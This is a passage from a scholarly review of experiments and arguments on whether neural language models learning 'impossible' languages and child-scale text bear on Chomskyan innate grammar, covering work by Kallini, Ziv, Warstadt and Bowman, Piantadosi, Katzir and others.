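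At every checkpoint, the natural version had the lowest average perplexity in 11 of the 12 languages. The exception was Italian, where swapping neighbours gave a slightly but not significantly lower perplexity. The natural version's advantage over the milder alterations often faded during training. In Arabic, its differences from the reversed and swapped-neighbour versions were no longer significant in roughly the second half of training.

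Yang and colleagues also found that not every natural language was easier for GPT-2 than every impossible one. Russian, Turkish and Arabic were all harder than English shuffled in windows of three. A classifier that used the perplexities to sort the languages into natural and impossible scored 0.75, where 1 is perfect.

Their last experiment tested word orders found in no known language, such as *books three the fantastically interesting*. These orders keep the noun phrase together, so they are much less extreme than a shuffle. GPT-2's perplexity was no higher for unattested orders than for attested ones. It was even lower than for the original text, probably because using a single order for every noun phrase made the text more predictable. However, on pairs of sentences that differed only in noun phrase order, models trained on unattested orders preferred the order they had been taught less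 consistently than models trained on attested ones.

Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, found no general advantage for natural languages over altered ones. They trained GPT-2 on 90 million word tokens of Wikipedia in each of nine languages, and on six altered versions of each. The natural language had the lower average perplexity over training in 28 of the 54 comparisons. Chance would give 27 on average, and would produce a result at least this far from 27 with probability 0.89.

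The average hides large differences between procedures. GPT-2 did better on the natural language in eight of nine cases when neighbours were swapped, but in only two of nine when the sentence was fully reversed and two of nine when its first and third words were exchanged. Exchanging two words changes so little that a chance-level result is not surprising. Counting wins also gives a tiny difference the same weight as a large one.

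Ziv and colleagues apparently trained each model only once, since they report about one hour per run and 81 hours for the 81 data sets. With several runs, they could have separated small but real preferences from noise. They also split text at spaces instead of using word pieces, and left out the gradual start to training that Kallini and colleagues used. They acknowledge that such choices could reverse the pattern, but argue that a measure of what makes a human language possible should not depend on them. This is a good argument against treating small perplexity gaps as evidence of a human-like bias, but it does not undermine the large gaps that the other studies repeatedly found for thoroughly shuffled text.

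The results for full reversal need a different caution, because reversed English still has nested phrases. *Very messy bookshelf* becomes *bookshelf messy very*, and its words still form a unit. Ziv and colleagues note that reversal does not conflict directly with hierarchical structure, though it violates other principles, such as those governing what pronouns refer to. Chomsky's example was an operation inside a grammar, such as a rule that forms a question by saying the statement backwards. A network can learn a reversed language well without having learned a rule of that kind. Reversing only the words after a randomly placed marker is a better test because it cuts across phrases, and GPT-2 learned that version nearly as well as the control.

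### Learning speed and larger models

Several studies from 2026 help to explain why scrambled text is hard. McInnerney, Storks and colleagues (2026), in *Informational Antilocality and the Locality Bias in LLMs*, built artificial languages in which nearby symbols give no help in predicting the next one. They generated several independent sequences and either placed them end to end or interleaved them:

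```
Control:       a1 a2 a3 a4 ...  b1 b2 b3 b4 ...  c1 c2 c3 c4 ...
Interleaved:   a1 b1 c1 a2 b2 c2 a3 b3 c3 a4 b4 c4 ...
```

In the interleaved language, the two symbols before a2 come from the other sequences and give no information about it, so the model has to look three places back. Because both languages contain the same symbols in a different order, a perfect learner would predict them equally well. McInnerney and colleagues made eight such pairs, with up to nine sequences each, and trained GPT-2 on about 80 million symbols of each language.

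GPT-2 learned all the languages almost perfectly, scoring within 1% of the best possible result. But it learned the interleaved ones more slowly, and the delay grew with the number of sequences. Most of the gap appeared in the first 5,000 training steps. DeBERTa, a model that fills in hidden words as BERT does, showed no delay, so the bias may come from reading left to right. These languages don't involve phrases, so distance alone can slow GPT-2 down.

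Yang and colleagues trained for 1,200 steps and Kallini and colleagues for 3,000. Some of the gaps they found might have closed with longer training, which weakens any inference from them, although steps on such different data are not directly comparable. McInnerney and colleagues also describe a 2026 study by Tianyang Xu and others in which models reached similar perplexity on natural text and text with unnatural word orders, but learned the unnatural text more slowly.

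Jia and colleagues tested larger models. The table shows how much higher, in percent, perplexity was on the altered text than on the control. The number after each model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

| Procedure | GPT-2 (0.1) | Llama 3.2 (3) | Qwen2.5 (0.5) | Qwen2.5 (14) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random shuffle | 84% | 92% | 34% | 39% |
| Fixed shuffle by length | 58% | 37% | 22% | 17% |
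| Even positions, then odd | 30% | 15% | 13% | 10% |
| Reversal after a marker | 10% | 7% | 6% | 3% |
| Marker four words after the verb | 33% | 13% | 2% | 1% |

As models get larger, the gaps shrink for every reversible procedure but persist for the random shuffle. One would expect this if better learners come closer to the limit that the text itself sets. Jia and colleagues instead attribute it to larger models relying more on meaning. But they count a language as keeping its meaning if a fixed rule can undo the alteration, so their results cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

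The larger models had also already learned English before Jia and colleagues fine-tuned them on altered English. Llama 3.2 had trained on about 9 trillion word pieces and Qwen2.5 on about 18 trillion, mostly ordinary text. A model that already knows English needs only to work out how the sentences were rearranged. The results show what the models can compute, and *Language Re-generation* (2026) warns against confusing that with what people can acquire. They provide little evidence about which languages an untrained network would favour.

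By contrast, *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) reports that GPT-2's final loss (average surprisal in natural-log units) was 0.83 on natural text, 1.81 on reversed text and 1.63 on text with a negation rule based on parity. These gaps are much larger than the others found for reversal, but the experiment had only one run per condition.

On balance, Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull were wrong that networks learn every system equally easily, since small networks learn heavily scrambled text more slowly and often less well. But the networks show no sign of the prohibition Chomsky proposed. They can learn reversals and counting rules, often with only a small delay, and their difficulties appear linked to distance and unpredictability. None of these comparisons shows that a linear rule is harder for GPT-2 to learn than an equally demanding hierarchical one.

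### People can learn some linear rules too

It is unclear how a human-like learner would handle an impossible language, because nobody can ethically raise a child on one. Researchers have instead taught artificial rules to people who already speak a language. *No Such Thing as a General Learner* (2024) describes an early case in 1993, when Neil Smith and colleagues taught Berber and Epun, an invented language with impossible elements, to Christopher, a savant who had learned many languages. His talent was so unusual that his case is a poor guide to other learners.

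In 2003, Mariacristina Musso and colleagues taught adults real rules of a foreign language along with invented ones that depended on word positions, and scanned their brains. The real and invented rules engaged different brain regions, which Chomsky's supporters cite as evidence that people do not process linear rules as language. But according to Futrell and Mahowald, participants learned the impossible version of Italian about as accurately and quickly as the real one. Hunter had allowed for this, noting that people might learn a simple counting rule using other mental abilities. Like Jia and colleagues' pretrained models, the adults had already learned a language before they were trained on a strange rule.

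If people can learn linear rules in a laboratory, a network's ability to learn them does not by itself distinguish it from people. It is more informative to see which rule a learner picks when the examples fit more than one. Experimenters test this in people by teaching them miniature languages that are ambiguous in this way, the same design that Warstadt and Bowman used with BERT. *Language Models Generalize to Human-like Word Order Preferences* (2026) uses it to test language models on one proposed universal of word order, so their choices can be compared directly with people's.

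## What model learning shows about innate grammar

Testing people and models on the same ambiguous examples can show directly whether they prefer the same rules, but most evidence so far comes from models alone. Applying that evidence to innate grammar requires an argument from what a network learned to what a child could learn. Warstadt and Bowman give one in their 2022 chapter, and much of the wider dispute is about its steps.

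### Removing an advantage from the learner

According to a thirteenth-century chronicle, the emperor Frederick II had children raised without hearing any language, to find out which language they would speak. Researchers can now instead withhold part of a language from a neural network's training text.

Warstadt and Bowman describe a learning scenario as a learner and its environment. The learner has an inductive bias, which in a network comes from its architecture, learning algorithm and settings. The environment determines the kind, amount and order of the input. An advantage is any innate bias or feature of the environment that makes the learner more likely to acquire a given target. In an ablation experiment, the researcher removes one advantage and tests whether the model still learns the target. If it does, that model did not need the advantage.

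Warstadt and Bowman give an example that uses sentences with three layers of embedded clauses, such as *I think you know that John told the lawyer where the girl lives*. The target ability is recognizing that *live* would be an agreement error here. To remove the advantage of direct exposure to such sentences, the researcher deletes them all from the training text. For illustration, Warstadt and Bowman assume that children have no hierarchical bias but do have grounding, meaning that they can connect words with what they see and do.

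Suppose a text-only model without a hierarchical bias passes the test. The children in the example have everything the model had, plus grounding, so if grounding can only help, they should also be able to learn the target without hearing triply embedded clauses. If the model fails, its failure doesn't show that children need the deleted sentences, because grounding might have made up for their absence, for instance by helping the learner tell singular from plural.

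Warstadt and Bowman compare the two kinds of learner roughly as follows:

| | Advantages of children | Advantages of typical language models |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | sight and other senses; interaction with people and surroundings; the melody of speech | many more words; edited writing; punctuation |
| Innate | more adjustable connections; general-purpose biases; perhaps biases specific to language | exact arithmetic; a larger working memory |

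If a model with no relevant advantage over children learns something, we can infer that children could learn it too. We can infer that children would fail where a model fails only if the model has every relevant advantage that they have. Warstadt and Bowman consider successes more informative than failures because it is much easier to limit a model to the amount of language a child gets than to give it a child's senses and conversations. If a weak model fails, they recommend adding something that children also have, such as images or interaction, and trying again.

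They concede that a bias could be unnecessary for learning and still be present. Something learnable might still be innate, because someone born with a piece of knowledge has an advantage over someone who has to acquire it. Even an ideal ablation experiment would remove only one argument for an innate bias.

### Conditions that are hard to meet

By Warstadt and Bowman's standard, neither of the main tests of indirect evidence settles the question for children. The filtered models that did best at rejecting Move-First were trained on a billion words, far more than a child hears. The PoSH-Bench models were trained on about as many words as a child hears and did poorly on questions, but they had no images, conversation or intonation to learn from.

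The argument also assumes that an extra advantage can only help. The table lists large working memory as an advantage of models, but if Newport is right, limited memory helps children learn. Since Warstadt and Bowman define an advantage by its effect on learning, only experiments can show which column an item belongs in. Richer input does not always help either. Mueller and Linzen's models, for example, did no better when their training text also included speech to children.

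Comparing the innate biases of children and models is harder still. Warstadt and Bowman measure the innate advantage of a learner L by how often it would end up with an acceptable grammar:

A(L, H*) = Σ P(e), summed over every environment e for which L(e) is in H*

Here L(e) is the grammar the learner reaches in environment e, H* is the set of acceptable grammars, and P(e) is the probability of that environment. If there are three possible environments, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, a learner that fails only in the rarest one scores 0.8, and a learner that succeeds only in the most common one scores 0.5.

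Nobody can calculate this score for children, because that would require knowing how children generalize in each environment, including the deprived ones. Researchers who knew that would have little need for the model. Warstadt and Bowman instead use a thought experiment, in which they expect a randomly chosen infant to favour the kinds of rule found in human languages more than a randomly chosen untrained network would. They support this with early experiments in which networks trained from scratch did not generalize hierarchically. The assumption is reasonable, but Ahuja and colleagues later found that networks trained to predict every word often learned the hierarchical rule from ambiguous data, so an untrained network may have more helpful biases than the early experiments suggested.

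### Whether a success or a failure is better evidence

Kodner, Payne and Heinz (2023), in *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century*, argue that failures are more informative than successes, for the practical reason that a model can pass a test without learning what the test is supposed to measure. In two thirds of BLiMP's subject-verb agreement sentences, the subject is right next to the verb. In the rest, another noun comes between them, but the verb always agrees with the leftmost noun. A model that followed the linear rule "agree with the leftmost noun" would get every pair right.

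In another field, visual question answering, models that saw only the four possible answers to questions about pictures chose correctly 52.9% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Models that also saw the pictures and questions reached 65.7%, so most of their apparent understanding came from patterns in the answers.

Kodner and colleagues' deeper reason is that different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour, just as a digital clock and an analogue clock can look identical from outside. They count a model's success as evidence about human thought only if there are already independent reasons to think that the model works as people do. A failure shows that this model, in this setting, is not a good model of human learning.

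The two sides are partly answering different questions. Kodner and colleagues ask whether a network is a good model of the human mind, while Warstadt and Bowman ask whether something can be learned without a particular advantage. A network could be a poor model of the mind and still show that the advantage isn't necessary, just as an aeroplane shows that flying doesn't require feathers. Pearl makes the related general point that a model is a proof or disproof of concept only for the theory of learning it implements.

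However, the objection about shortcuts applies to both questions. A model that passes a test by a shortcut has not learned the target, so its success doesn't show that the target can be learned. For example, Reali and Christiansen's bigram model passed a test of yes/no questions by relying on the word pairs *who is* and *that is*. Warstadt and Bowman's preference for successes as evidence is justified only when the test rules out such shortcuts.

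### The case that models refute Chomsky's approach

In *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language*, Piantadosi (2024) draws the strongest conclusion from the success of language models. Piantadosi argues that linguists in Chomsky's tradition insisted for decades that a learner needs innate grammatical principles, such as binding principles and island constraints. Nobody built those principles into language models, yet the models write fluent text with embedded clauses, correct agreement and well-formed questions. Piantadosi concludes that a system can discover hierarchical structure that isn't built in, and that predicting words provides enough information to learn most of grammar.

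Piantadosi also regards a trained network as a theory of language, and explains this with an example from physics. Suppose a physicist does not know whether gravity weakens in proportion to distance r or to its square. One equation can cover both possibilities:

F(r, α) = α × 1/r + (1 − α) × 1/r²

The physicist adjusts α until the equation fits the measurements. If the best value is close to 0, 1/r² fits the data better, and if it is close to 1, 1/r does. Choosing the number is therefore a way of choosing between theories. On Piantadosi's account, training a language model does the same with billions of numbers and a far larger space of theories. But nobody wrote these theories down beforehand, so researchers have to work out afterwards what the trained network represents.

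Language models prove that a learner can acquire hierarchical grammar without being taught its rules. They are weaker evidence against the poverty of the stimulus argument, which concerns the amount and kind of language that children hear. Piantadosi accepts that current models train on at least a few thousand times more text than children hear, but thinks that most of it teaches meaning and knowledge of the world. In support, Piantadosi cites the finding by Zhang and colleagues that models need only 10 to 100 million words to represent most grammatical features. However, the RoBERTa experiments on ambiguous tasks showed that a model can represent a feature without preferring rules that use it, and the PoSH-Bench models were still close to chance on questions after training on 100 million words. Piantadosi predicted that small changes to the networks would make it possible to learn from child-scale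 text. Experiments since then have neither confirmed this nor ruled it out.

In an example from Piantadosi that bears directly on Move-Main, ChatGPT turned *The accordion that is being repaired is out in the rain* into *Is the accordion that is being repaired out in the rain?* The answer is correct, but ChatGPT's vast training text must have included a great many decisive questions. Piantadosi adds that asking which *is* to move makes sense only if speakers derive questions from statements, which they may not. Even if they don't, a child has to learn that ChatGPT's question is grammatical and that *Is the accordion that being repaired is out in the rain?* is not.

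### The case that models are poor theories of language

Chomsky objects that language models explain too little because they can learn too much. In remarks that Piantadosi quotes, he imagines a physicist who announces a theory consisting of the words "Anything goes." This theory allows every law of nature, known or unknown, and everything impossible as well. On this view, a theory of language should explain why languages have the form they do rather than some other form. In a 2012 interview, Chomsky similarly argued that a computer fed endless video of what happens outside a window might predict the next events better than a physics department could, but would not provide the understanding that science aims for.

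Piantadosi replies that no learner treats all patterns alike. A three-layer network can in principle approximate any computable function, but it predicts text badly, while a Transformer predicts it well. The experiments on impossible languages only partly support this reply. Scrambled text slowed learning in small networks much more than reversals and counting rules did, so the networks' biases do not explain why human languages avoid reversals and counting rules.

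Roni Katzir, who took part in the experiments on parasitic gaps, replied to Piantadosi in 2023 that a model of human learning should be tested on whether it makes at least the same distinctions as people after receiving a similar amount of language. The models that Katzir and colleagues tested on gaps in coordinated phrases failed this test, even after far more input than a child gets. A later model that learned the pattern from still more text would not help Piantadosi's case, because people learn it from much less. GPT-5.4's high scores on PoSH-Bench therefore do not refute Katzir's argument, although they do show that a network can make many of these distinctions.

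Katzir also points to restrictions that hold across languages. In English, *How did you know the man who broke the window?* cannot be a question about how the man broke it, so *with a hammer* is not a possible answer. No known language allows *how* to modify a verb inside a relative clause in this way, and none has a sound pattern that requires words to be palindromes. If children had no biases beyond those of a neural network, it would be hard to explain why these restrictions hold in every known language.

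Piantadosi thinks memory limits or communicative pressures could explain these gaps. Children can learn mirror-image sequences, and monkeys can too, though with much more difficulty. The absence of palindromes from sound systems therefore need not mean that people are genetically unable to learn them. This is a reason to test other explanations, but it does not show that any of them is right.

Piantadosi also accuses the critics of inconsistency because they used to say that grammar could not be learned without innate knowledge, and now object that networks learn too much, including impossible languages, while still complaining that networks need too much data. The two current objections are compatible, since a learner with weak biases could learn many kinds of system, human or otherwise, and need a lot of evidence for each.

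### The case that learning needs constraints

Kodner and colleagues base their main argument on computational learning theory, the mathematical study of what a learner can acquire from given data. A learning problem specifies which languages a learner must acquire, what kinds of data it will receive, and how much time and memory it may use. Tightening one of these requirements means relaxing another. No learner can acquire every computable language from every kind of data with a feasible amount of time and memory. Kodner and colleagues conclude that a child who learns quickly from limited data must be choosing from a restricted set of grammars.

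Piantadosi cited a 2007 proof by Nick Chater and Paul Vitányi that an ideal learner can acquire any computable language from grammatical examples alone. Kodner and colleagues reply that the proof places its restriction on the data, which must be sentences generated by a computable probability distribution. The proof also lets the learner perform calculations that no computer can carry out. It shows that an idealized learner could succeed, but not that a child or a network could do so in a few years.

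In response, Piantadosi points out that a large set of possible grammars does not always require a large amount of data. Each bit of information can halve the number of likely grammars. Since 2²⁰ is a little over a million, 20 perfectly informative bits could pick out one grammar from a million. The calculation is correct, but the sentences a child hears must contain the relevant information. A simple question that fits both Move-Main and Move-First does not help a child choose between them, however often the child hears it. The choice then depends on the child's bias or on evidence from other sentences, so the calculation does not settle the original dispute about indirect evidence.

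Pearl agrees that children must restrict the grammars they consider, but finds that the necessary restrictions depend on the evidence they learn from. Learners that receive only grammatical examples need strong restrictions, but they need fewer if they also get information about what is ungrammatical. Computational models of learning suggest that children might also manage with fewer restrictions by ignoring misleading parts of what they hear, or by using evidence from a wider range of sentences, for example by learning about one pronoun from the behaviour of other pronouns.

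According to one traditional theory of syntactic islands, children are born with a list of special phrase boundaries, called bounding nodes, that limit how far a question word can be from its gap. Pearl and Jon Sprouse built a learner that needed no such list, only sentences with their ordinary phrases marked. Their result weakens the case for that particular innate principle.

### A position between the two

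In *How Linguistics Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Language Models* (2025), Futrell and Mahowald reject both the view that language models have nothing to teach linguists and the view that linguists' theories of structure are now obsolete. They defended this position in 2026 against the many researchers who had commented on the article.

Futrell and Mahowald argue that what a learner receives does not determine what it can represent, since children learn from sound and still form representations of meaning and phrase structure. They are replying to an argument that goes back to Chomsky's work in the 1950s. According to that argument, simple models that predict a word from the few words before it cannot capture grammar, so language models, which also learn from strings of words, cannot either. A model can also be both probabilistic and hierarchical, since a grammar can generate nested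 phrases and assign a probability to each sentence.

Futrell and Mahowald write that language models "do not argue against innate biases." They object to the view that these biases must be narrowly linguistic and absolute. A learner with an absolute bias never adopts an excluded rule, while one with a soft bias adopts it if the evidence is strong enough. The tree networks of McCoy and colleagues had a soft bias, since they favored Move-Main but learned Move-First when the data clearly supported it. Futrell and Mahowald allow that soft biases may be innate and even specific to language.

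Futrell and Mahowald also warn against treating the current limits of models as permanent. When Steven Pinker and Alan Prince criticized an early neural network model of the English past tense in 1988, much of their criticism concerned an odd way of encoding sounds that researchers later abandoned. Such examples are a good reason not to dismiss all networks because one fails, but the same reasoning could excuse every failure. Futrell and Mahowald avoid this by accepting that it would be informative if some structures proved unlearnable from as much language as people get. Their claim that general-purpose learners have acquired the core of language is well supported for large models, but much less so for models trained on about as much language as a child gets.

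### Whether a network can count as unbiased

The two sides of the debate cite different parts of Marco Baroni's view of neural networks. Piantadosi cites his idea that trained networks are theories of language. Kodner and colleagues quote his claim that networks are "not blank slates" because their designs contain substantial biases that help with language. If Baroni is right, a network's success shows which biases are sufficient, but it cannot show that a learner needs none.

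Kodner and colleagues support this with a 2020 experiment in which Eugene Kharitonov and Rahma Chaabouni trained networks on a few examples that fitted both a hierarchical and a linear rule. Transformers and LSTMs with attention then followed the hierarchical rule, while LSTMs without attention and convolutional networks followed the linear one. But Petty and Frank's Transformers followed a linear rule when forming English questions. A network design can evidently be strongly biased toward different kinds of rule on different tasks, which makes it hard to say how biased it is in general.

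Every learner needs some bias to generalize, so Warstadt and Bowman do not require a model to be unbiased. To test whether a particular bias is necessary, they need a model that lacks that bias and has no stronger relevant biases than a child. They also point out that a learner can gain an advantage from being able to represent fewer grammars, provided that the ones it cannot represent are wrong, as with the learner that Perfors, Tenenbaum and Regier built.

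In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) take the amount of data that language models need as evidence that the models lack human-like biases. They add that a pretrained network can have very different biases from one that starts from scratch. A nativist can accept both points and conclude that children must start out with something that networks lack, but an empiricist can also accept them and ask whether children acquire their biases during their first years of hearing language, much as BERT may have done from text.

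### Whether behaviour reveals grammar

Linguists distinguish competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, what the speaker does with it. Nearly all tests of language models measure performance. Warstadt and Bowman accept that two systems can behave alike but work differently inside, but they argue that each additional similarity is evidence of a shared mechanism. Tests therefore need to cover several kinds of behaviour, including mistakes.

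Children's mistakes often differ from those of networks. Kodner and colleagues report that children learning English, German or Spanish produce forms like *feeled* in 5% to 10% of cases. They make the opposite mistake, such as saying *wang* for *winged* by analogy with *sang*, less than 1% of the time in all three languages. Over four decades, researchers have found that networks do not reproduce this imbalance, even when they inflect most verbs correctly.

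How researchers score behaviour also matters. Kodner and colleagues point to an LSTM from 2019 that classified sentences as acceptable or unacceptable with roughly 75% accuracy. Its answers correlated with the correct labels at only about 0.3, compared with 0.65 to 0.8 for people. A model can achieve high accuracy by accepting nearly everything if most test sentences are acceptable.

According to Katzir, a more basic difference is that people can recognize that a sentence is grammatical but unlikely, whereas language models judge sentences by how likely they are. People who misread a sentence with several nested clauses can often work it out with more time, which shows that they knew more than their first response suggested. Extra time does not help a model, so Katzir argues that its mistakes reveal flaws in its knowledge.

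Griffiths and colleagues give some reasons to doubt this contrast. Researchers attribute people's trouble with deeply nested clauses to limited memory, and the same explanation may apply to some network failures. Developers now also train models to write out reasoning steps before answering, which lets the models use extra time. Neither point shows that networks have the human distinction between competence and performance, but both make it harder to infer what a model knows directly from its errors.

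Asking a model about grammar and measuring its probabilities can also give different results. *Large language models have learned to use language* (2025), a commentary on Futrell and Mahowald's article, says that models trained only to predict text seem unable to judge grammaticality when asked, although their probabilities are sensitive to it. Futrell and Mahowald suspect that a model may use different mechanisms for writing sentences and for answering questions about them. They criticize a test in which a model had to imagine that *glart* means both an alien and the act of pleasing, and then judge *Glarts glarts glart glarts glarts*. Many people would fail that test even though they clearly know their language.

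### Whether text is a fair substitute for what children hear

Warstadt and Bowman think that spaces, punctuation and edited sentences give models fairly limited help. Models trained on recorded speech would make a better comparison, but in 2022 the best of them scored only 58% on a spoken version of BLiMP, compared with over 79% for RoBERTa models trained on 100 million words of text. The gap could come from the help that text provides or from the difficulty of learning from raw sound, so it does not show how much easier it is to learn grammar from text.

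Pearl points out that researchers cannot assume that children learn from everything they hear. A child first uses what she already knows to extract words and phrases from the sound, then learns from only some of them, which Pearl calls her "acquisitional intake." Suppose a parent asks, *Why did you think it was a good idea to draw on the wall?* The parent wants to know the reason for the thought, but a child preoccupied with the drawing might connect *why* with *draw* instead, and so learn something different about question words.

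A model trained on transcripts of adult speech does not have to find words in sound, but it learns from every word in the text. A child may learn from only some of what she hears. Selective learning might protect her from misleading examples or cause her to miss decisive ones, so giving both learners the same number of words does not by itself give them equal evidence. This also affects nativist arguments, because a child may not notice every decisive question that researchers count in recordings.

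### Whether the necessary bias must be specific to language

Linguistic nativism also requires the innate bias to be specific to language, and this is difficult to show for a preference for hierarchical rules. Warstadt and Bowman note that people also use hierarchical structure in music and in sorting things into categories. Chomsky's more recent theory reduces the core of what is innate to an operation called Merge, which joins two elements into a larger unit and can apply to its own output. He argues that Merge evolved mainly for thought and was later used for language. Warstadt and Bowman therefore suspect that whether Merge counts as specific to language is largely a matter of terminology.

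Piantadosi argues that hierarchy is not specific to syntax, citing studies that found hierarchical behaviour in other primates and in crows. Those findings suggest that a general ability to handle nested patterns could have existed before language. They don't explain why a child would apply that ability to yes/no questions instead of using a simpler rule about word order.

Kodner and colleagues ask what a successful network's biases would be if not a form of universal grammar, the traditional name for the innate basis of language. Piantadosi answers that the name applies only if the biases are innate, specific to language and similar to what Chomsky's tradition proposed. If universal grammar means any bias that makes language learnable, nearly everyone in the debate believes in it, and no experiment with a network could disprove it. Learning theory does not establish universal grammar in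 Piantadosi's narrower sense, because it shows only that a learner needs constraints of some kind.

Jon Rawski and Jeffrey Heinz objected that a network's biases depend on its design and so are specific in their own way. Futrell and Mahowald replied that every learner's biases would then be specific, and the distinction between general and specific learners would lose its purpose. They call a learner general if its biases do not restrict it to learning language. Such a learner may still have biases that suit language well, such as GPT-2's apparent preference for information locality.

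### What each side can concede

Many of these claims are compatible. Warstadt and Bowman can accept that children are born with a hierarchical bias, because they ask only whether learning requires one. Piantadosi already accepts that networks have biases, and could accept general innate ones. His position would be hard to defend if networks matched children only after researchers had built in the grammatical principles that Chomsky's tradition proposes.

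Chomsky and Katzir can grant that a large model may master English grammar. Katzir also allows that a learner with suitable biases could acquire that grammar from enough text. A network with no relevant built-in bias would weaken their case if it learned from the input a child receives and reached the same judgements as children, including judgements about islands and coordinated phrases. Even then, they could argue that networks do not explain why certain patterns are missing from every known language.

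Kodner and colleagues could accept such a network too, and look for the design constraints that allowed it to succeed. Almost no result could count against their position, because every successful learner has constraints. Baroni's position is similar, since a network that learns grammar on its own may owe its success to its architecture. Experiments that change the architecture but keep the text the same can test more specific claims about which constraints matter.

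Futrell and Mahowald can accept innate biases that are specific to language, as long as they can be soft. Their view would be weakened if general learners repeatedly failed on child-scale input while learners given strict grammatical principles succeeded. Pearl can accept any of these outcomes, since each would be evidence about one theory of learning. Pearl treats a network's failure on a child's amount of text as evidence against that network's combination of biases, input and learning method, and would next change one of the three.
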